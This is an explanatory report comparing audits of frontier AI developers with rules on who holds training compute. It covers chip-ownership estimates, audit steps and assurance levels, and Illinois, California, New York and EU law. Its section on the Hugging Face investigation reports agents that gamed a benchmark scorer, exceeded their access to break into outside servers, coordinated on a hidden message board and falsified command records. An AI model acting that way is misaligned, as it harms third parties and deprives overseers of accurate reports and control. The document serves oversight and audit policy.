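# Auditing Frontier AI Versus Controlling Who Holds Training Compute

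## What are the two strategies, and who holds the compute today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Only a few companies train such models. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Governments that want to oversee this work have two main strategies. One is auditing, in which outsiders examine the models and the companies that make them. The other is regulating computing power, or "compute". Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a government can set rules on how companies use them, who may have them, or who owns them.

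### Terms and arithmetic

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are not yet useful. In training, the developer (a company that trains frontier models, whether or not it owns the chips it uses) feeds the model text and other data, cut into small units called tokens. Software measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, repeating the process over trillions of tokens. Deployment is when the developer puts the trained model to use, whether in a chatbot, in a programming tool or within the company. Running a trained model is called inference, and it can use the same chips as training.

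An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A developer can evaluate its own model, but an audit requires an outside party to examine the developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. Audits include evaluations, and the auditor may also read incident logs, interview staff or check who can copy the model's parameters.

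Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. A model with one trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and for these N counts only the part in use.)

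Performing 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that the industry often uses as a yardstick. Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that rate. Together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips and data centres, lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer that managed to train entirely in 8-bit, at the same 40%, would finish in about 15 days. The total FLOP would be the same, but an inspector who counted chips and days would record about half as many chip-days.

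### What "control" can mean

People use "control over who holds compute" to mean at least three policies. A government can regulate how chips are used without changing who holds them, for example by requiring cloud companies to report any customer whose training run passes a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It can also limit who may obtain chips, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips for China. The most far-reaching policy changes who owns compute, either by barring one company from owning both cloud services and AI models (structural separation) or by having the state buy computing capacity and allocate it by public rules (public compute).

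Evidence for one of these policies does not necessarily support the others. For example, learning that export controls slow a foreign competitor would not help predict whether a publicly owned data centre would train models more cautiously than a private one.

Supporters of the two strategies disagree over motives. Those who favour controlling compute argue that an audit examines a company's conduct but doesn't change the money and rivalry that push it towards risk, whereas whoever allocates compute can change what is worth building. Those who favour audits reply that counting chips reveals little about whether a model is dangerous, and that a new holder of the compute may have the same motives as the old one.

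### Who owns the chips

Nvidia designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI compute, and AMD, Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) design most of the rest. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the chips for the four American designers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that goes into the chips. The supply chain therefore has fewer companies at the manufacturing stage than at any later stage, and the stages with the fewest companies are outside the United States.

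Someone then buys the finished chips and installs them in a data centre, and even then ownership can be split among several parties. In explaining how it assigns chips to owners, Epoch AI notes that Oracle leases most of its data-centre buildings and spends most of its investment on the equipment inside, and that outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's large site in Memphis. The developer that trains on the chips may be yet another company.

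Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (companies that own very large fleets of data centres) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these H100-equivalents, so Google depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do. The largest owner outside the five is probably CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company with about 850,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI had about 550,000 in its two Memphis sites.

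Chinese companies held just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. By comparison, its median estimate for all the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000. Epoch also estimates where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Based on customs records and domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

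No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch estimates who owns them from financial data. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers; in the quarter ending in January 2026, the top five accounted for slightly over half. Epoch divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, which through 2024 gave Microsoft about 21%, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. Keeping Meta at 11% in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's total investment fell during a building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch raised Meta to about 13%. It credits TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Epoch then runs a simulation that repeatedly samples each uncertain input, and publishes the median and a 90% interval.

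Epoch AI's figures are careful estimates, and they have already been revised. An earlier edition gave the same five companies about two-thirds of the world's compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI's changelog recorded a correction for some Oracle chips that had also been counted in the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. Removing that excess raises two-thirds to about 70%, which would account for most of the difference from the current figure. Two other limits matter for anyone who wants to write the numbers into law. Epoch AI cautions that the H100-equivalent is an approximate conversion, most accurate for training, because it compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed and ignores memory and software. Epoch AI also assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", which is reasonable for research but would not hold up in court.

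The figures also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. The five hyperscalers' capital spending that quarter was $230 billion, 118% more than a year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Since the same five companies are doing so much of the buying, their share has probably not fallen much, but nobody has published an estimate for late 2026 that would settle it.

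### Who uses them, and for what

Ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, covering the compute that five developers use for research, training and inference combined. The medians and intervals below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
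|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The rows are not equally solid. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch turns power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases track the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. An independent route, through the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, arrives at 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. (For the end of 2024 the two routes agree less well, at 506,000 and 384,000.)

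Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, and this one is hard to square with reported spending. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or a surge in capacity late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch also has some physical evidence, an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100-equivalents that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic.

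The shares for Google and Meta are even harder to estimate, because both companies own their chips and do not disclose how they divide them. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch has to guess how much of each half DeepMind uses, and estimates the total at 46% of the operating fleet, with a range from 32% to 67%. Its estimate for the share of Meta's fleet used by the frontier laboratory is less precise, from 33% to 81%, since recommendation systems for posts and advertisements use much of the rest. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in the table could easily be an artefact of these guesses.

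The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming it takes three months to install a chip after its sale, so the five developers together used roughly 38%. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generation, biology, robotics and the ranking of social-media feeds. A rule that applied to every large owner of AI chips would therefore cover a great deal of computing with no connection to frontier training. That may change if the frontier developers' share grows. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic held 20% of the world's compute between them and quadrupled their fleets each year while the world's stock tripled, their share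 would double in two and a half years.

Training uses only part of a developer's compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference; the year before, research and training took a larger share. Anthropic leans further towards research. According to its IPO prospectus, made public in October 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), calculated that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending, down from 44% a year earlier, and that training, research and the company's own use of its models accounted for at least 66%. These figures are partly the outlet's estimates, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split.

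Even the research share overstates how much compute goes into any one model. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to earlier work by Epoch. The 10^26 FLOP run in the example above, which uses 100,000 H100s, would have occupied about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 for a month, or about 16% of SpaceXAI's. A developer can start such a run by reassigning chips it already rents for other work. To detect the run, a government would need to know how the chips are being used, not just who acquired them.

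### Renting from competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter item on Anthropic's amended prospectus, puts the company's minimum commitments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. Once a supplier delivers the capacity, Anthropic must pay for it even if the chips sit idle. Tom's Hardware reads the original filing as letting Anthropic leave the Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier committed a serious breach and failed to fix it.

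The total Anthropic has committed to spend on compute is uncertain. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts it at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware gets $782 billion to $807 billion by adding together firm minimums, upper limits and estimates. The total is redacted in the company's prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Actual spending is much smaller so far but is rising fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

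Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). All three have also invested in it. Anthropic warns future shareholders that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn enough about its business to compete with it better. To depend on them less, it has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases compute from outside partners who find the site and the electricity and run the data centre.

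SpaceXAI trains its own models on chips it owns, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. This gave a competitor the use of a block of compute about half the size of SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, while SpaceXAI kept ownership. The agreements could be worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but after the first months of 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

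### Whom a rule would bind

A government could place requirements on the developer of a frontier model. The developer decides what to train and when to release it, can show an auditor the model, and can count its own training compute. But OpenAI could not fit a monitoring device to chips that belong to Microsoft, and if OpenAI ignored an order to stop, the government would still need someone who could switch the machines off.

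The owner of the chips can do that. The owner also knows how many chips a customer rents and how much power they draw, and there are few owners to supervise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a duty on cloud companies therefore adds a second party who could report or interrupt a training run. But Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic as supplier, reseller and shareholder, which gives them reasons to overlook its conduct. They also compete with it, so they have reasons to welcome an excuse to cut it off. Suspending service would be a serious step under contracts of this size, and the law would have to make clear that a supplier obeying an order does not breach its contract.

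Google and Meta both own chips and develop AI models, as does SpaceXAI for the chips it keeps. A rule requiring cloud providers to report their customers would miss DeepMind's training on Google's TPUs unless it also covered a company's use of its own machines. Without that provision, the rule would put the two developers that rent compute under closer watch than the three that own it.

Renting from many suppliers creates a different problem, because each supplier sees only the part of the work it hosts. Anthropic has built software that moves its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips in several companies' data centres. OpenAI, which long depended on Microsoft, now also buys from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. A compute threshold applies to the total compute used for one model. Only the developer can calculate that total, unless an authority collects reports from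 every supplier and can match them to a single training run.

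## How is a frontier AI developer audited, and what can an audit establish?

Only the company that trained a frontier model knows much of what a government would want to learn about it, such as how it behaved in tests, which versions staff use and who approved the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an auditor can get this evidence. Some of its 48 contributors work at organisations whose business is assessing AI models, and they stand to gain from more auditing. The paper proposes a procedure based on financial auditing, aviation and other fields, and on the few assessments that AI companies had allowed by the end of 2025. By the contributors' own account, the practice they describe did not yet exist in full.

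### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer first agree on a scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse means using a model to mount cyberattacks, develop weapons or commit fraud. Unintended behaviour ranges from an AI system deleting files it wasn't asked to touch to people losing control of a system. Information security covers the theft or sabotage of the model and the theft of users' data. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interactions with a system, such as emotional dependence on it. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, and found that it covers every case involving a frontier system and serious harm. The list leaves out slow, society-wide changes, such as people losing skills that they hand over to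 AI.

An audit should also cover the whole company, because a test of one product can miss risks elsewhere. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public service. The product itself can change after the test, when someone relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when software chains many harmless-looking requests into a harmful task. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the stored parameters exposed, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine hardware and management as well as models, including what the company uses its compute for, who can stop a release, and whether staff cut corners.

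Next, the auditor needs claims to check, such as a developer's statement that its safeguards block a certain kind of misuse. The auditor also compares the company's conduct with its published policies, the law and good industry practice, because a company that promises little would otherwise pass easily. In January 2026, developers' claims about their safeguards were often vague, which is one reason outside assessors had verified so few of them. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results.

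The auditor and developer first negotiate access, because a leak could expose the developer's trade secrets. The company can have auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops, or divide the most sensitive material among several people. If the developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want a test environment that the company cannot observe. Auditors then run their tests, read internal documents and interview staff, and they should be free to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

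The developer sees the draft findings and has the right to correct errors, supply missing evidence and dispute the conclusions. The auditor records any objections, and unresolved disputes go to arbitration. The developer may also fix a problem before publication, which is good for safety but can make the final report milder than the draft. The full report goes to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Both the report and the summary should list anything the auditor did not examine and give the reason, including any refusal of access.

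Finally, an audit's findings apply to a stated model version, set of safeguards and way of offering the model to users, and they should lapse when any of these changes materially. The industry has not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review management once or twice a year, examine each major training run or release as it happens, and use software to monitor the public service continuously.

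### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with query access can test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network by sending it requests and reading its answers. One success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a more skilled questioner might have succeeded. Companies can also provide a version trained not to refuse, which helps the auditor tell inability from refusal.

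Partial access to a model's internals adds the chain of thought, which is text the model writes while working towards an answer, and the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Full access also includes the parameters. An auditor may then find signs that the model held back an ability or, if the company allows it, train the model a little further to see how close it is to acquiring a new one. But researchers cannot yet read parameters as they would read ordinary program code, so even auditors with full access must interpret much of what they find.

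To find out whether the developer has a more dangerous model that it did not mention, the auditor needs company records. Training logs, incident reports, meeting minutes and records of compute use can reveal an undeclared system or a safety objection that managers overruled. The developer writes these records, so the auditor has to compare them with one another and with what staff say in interviews.

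### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on time, access and method. The level indicates how much confidence the findings deserve, whether they are good or bad, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Evidence | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
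| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, some documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards or paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals, samples of logs and compute records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
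| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

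At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered directly. AAL-3 is for readers who want strong grounds to believe nothing important is missing, and AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4.

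A January 2026 paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and says AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might arrive in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though the paper marks both dates as uncertain. It also gives rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Even the largest of these sums is small compared with the developers' compute contracts. Skilled auditors and the technology for checking that nothing is missing are much harder to get than the money.

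### One claim at two levels

Take a developer that says, "Our safeguards stop customers from using the model to attack computer networks." At AAL-1 the auditor has perhaps three weeks. The first job is to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and confirm that the model can do the harmful work without them. If it can't, the test says nothing about the safeguards. The auditor then turns the filters back on and tries, say, 400 harmful requests that the company has never seen. Suppose that all 400 fail. If $p$ is the chance that any one request of this kind gets through, the largest value of $p$ that would still produce no successes 5% of the time satisfies

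$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.75%. So the result is compatible with up to 7,500 successes in a million similar attempts. Even that bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and real attackers keep changing their approach until something works. The auditor can fairly report that three weeks of testing found no way past the safeguards. The report could not say that the public service uses the same filters every day, or that a business customer doesn't have a version without them.

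An AAL-2 auditor has months to look into those questions. The auditor can remove the safeguards one at a time to learn which ones are effective, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check whether it reported them honestly. The auditor also checks that the company is selling the same model that is being tested, and has specialists spend much longer trying to defeat the filters. The auditor has to do some of this work through ordinary customer accounts, because an attacker may split a harmful task among several accounts, and a company that recognises the auditor's accounts may treat them differently.

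The records matter as much as the tests. The auditor might pick 20 past alerts and trace what happened to each one. If staff closed half of them unread, the safeguards did not work as described, however well the filters performed. If the tests and records show no problems, the auditor can say that the safeguards worked as described for the products and period sampled, though a company determined to hide an unprotected version could still do so.

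### What outside assessors do now

At the start of 2026, most assessors had only the same access as the public, according to Brundage and colleagues. The few who could test a model before release rarely got it more than a few weeks ahead, and sometimes had only days. Some developers updated the model during testing, which invalidated the earlier results. Confidential contracts usually set the terms, so outsiders seldom learn how much time an assessor had.

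Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and have found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues cite this testing as an example of deeper access, along with pilots by two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. They knew of no case in which any of these evaluators had access to more than queries, chain of thought, model versions that do not refuse requests, some internal documents, written assurances and one staff interview. The UK institute and Anthropic have also tried a method that hides the tests from the company and the model from the tester, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

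In a LessWrong post, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says these assessors do two different jobs. Some generate facts, for example by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Others analyse existing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Buck thinks the two jobs need different skills and criticises Brundage and colleagues for conflating them. He expects AI companies to keep producing most of the facts that matter. If so, an audit's success will depend mainly on whether the auditor can tell when the company's evidence is incomplete.

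For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got more direct access to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and more editorial independence, than assessors had had before. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and studied how staff used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using software. Buck notes that METR deliberately made the four companies very hard to compare, which may have made them more willing to share information but leaves readers unable to tell which one has the most to fix.

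The exercise had some features of AAL-2, since METR looked at several systems and at use inside the companies, so the January judgement about the peak of current practice may already be a little out of date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The companies take part voluntarily.

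### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited in two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt.

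Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, according to their report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and provided a much fuller set after the investigators pointed out gaps. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought, a copy of the main message board, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the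 data.

They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The trouble began with faulty tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks tried to fool the scoring program instead. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. They were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

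The agents also tried to falsify the evidence, which auditors usually worry the company will do. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the permitted method, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a false record of a command. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications.

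To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators could not read everything and had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They caught it making mistakes. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

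The investigation was also limited from the start. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model in the attack, an unreleased research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. The scope also ended on July 13, although agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the engagement. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting choices reflected a worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

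Critics found these terms too narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, required by law if companies won't grant it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had argued that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. On the seven agreed questions, though, Wijk and colleagues had far more direct evidence than an AAL-1 auditor would normally see. They established in detail what the agents did but could not say whether OpenAI was now safe.

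### What a product audit would have missed

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public but ran without its cybersecurity filters for the test. An auditor who examined only the public version would have tested it with the filters on. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, so the auditor could have given the product a favorable and accurate report shortly before the attack.

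The weaknesses were in places customers never see: a package store that every agent could write to, a benchmark full of impossible tasks, and a powerful model with internet access it was not supposed to have. An audit of the whole company would at least have included the test environment in its scope. It might also have picked up a warning, because OpenAI has since said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An AAL-2 auditor receives information on past incidents, but that would have helped only if OpenAI had known about the boards and recorded them. The auditor also works from samples, and so could easily have missed the package store.

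METR's risk report, which covered internal models, appeared on May 19, seven weeks before the tests began. Its warning about agents running without human knowledge was close to what happened, but it was general and did not identify the package store. Checking the computer security would not have been enough either. Researchers told Axios that better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). An auditor would also have to examine how the models behave when a task goes wrong.

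### Limits of testing, and the auditors' replies

ExploitGym also illustrates a common problem with evaluations. If a third of its tasks are impossible, a model that scores 60% may have solved nearly everything it could, and anyone who treats the score as a measure of hacking ability will underestimate the model. Other tests are unrepresentative because they use short, tidy problems or their answers have leaked into the training data. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In response, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should keep their questions private, base them on realistic use and get the developer to commit to not training on them, though companies have often declined to make that commitment.

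A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. Auditors can then no longer use it to tell which model is more capable, or how far a new one has advanced. Saturation also changes the safety argument a developer has to make. While a model fails a test of dangerous ability, the developer can say that it is not yet capable of serious harm. Once the model passes, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, which is much harder to test from outside. Brundage and colleagues found little third-party work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat, and they want auditors to do much more of it.

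Developers also change their models after the test, often without telling anyone. Auditors can compare statistical "fingerprints" of a model's answers to see whether the company has replaced it. These methods are new, and researchers have hardly studied whether they would detect a change to a model's filters or standing instructions. A cautious auditor would therefore also want the company's change records.

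Deliberate deception is the hardest problem for auditors. Financial auditors have a weak record of detecting fraud, even though they have much older standards and better access than AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues do not claim that AAL-1 or AAL-2 audits would catch deception. They propose further measures for the higher levels, including rewards for whistleblowers, several independent audit teams, and accounting for a company's compute closely enough to expose a hidden training run.

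They also say that when a company withholds evidence without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Buck thinks this can make the auditor's conclusions less credible. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. But if the auditor gives a best guess instead, a company whose practices are worse than outsiders think benefits from staying silent.

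## What obliges a developer to be audited and to act on the findings?

METR, Apollo Research and the other outside assessors of frontier models worked at the companies' invitation. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass a law requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can examine models itself. It can also tell a developer to take a model off the market, a power that none of the three state laws provides.

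The main duties in all three states apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each such company must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks.

| Law | Who is covered | What is examined | Who chooses the examiner | Who sees the result | What can follow |
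|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and with the company's own framework | The developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers; some duties for smaller ones | The developer reports on itself | No auditor required | The public; a state office receives incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
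| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose an audit, and their auditors | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The company | The company | The audit can count as evidence in court; a bad auditor can lose its registration |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The developer reports on itself | No auditor required | The public; a state office receives incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
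| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documents, the model and, if necessary, its source code | The Commission | The Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Anthropic supported the bill and had representatives at the signing, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes the audit in detail. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) lists the same penalties and starting dates for the signed law as the engrossed bill does.

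The framework, and therefore the audit, deals only with very large harms. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes ordinary fraud and users' emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine.

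The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include publishing a framework that covers ten topics, following it, and publishing a report with each new model. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor is not asked to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that sets a very high bar for what counts as dangerous can pass if it sticks to it. After a critical audit report, the company could also loosen the framework instead of changing its conduct, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

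One strength of the Act is that it covers models the public never sees. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

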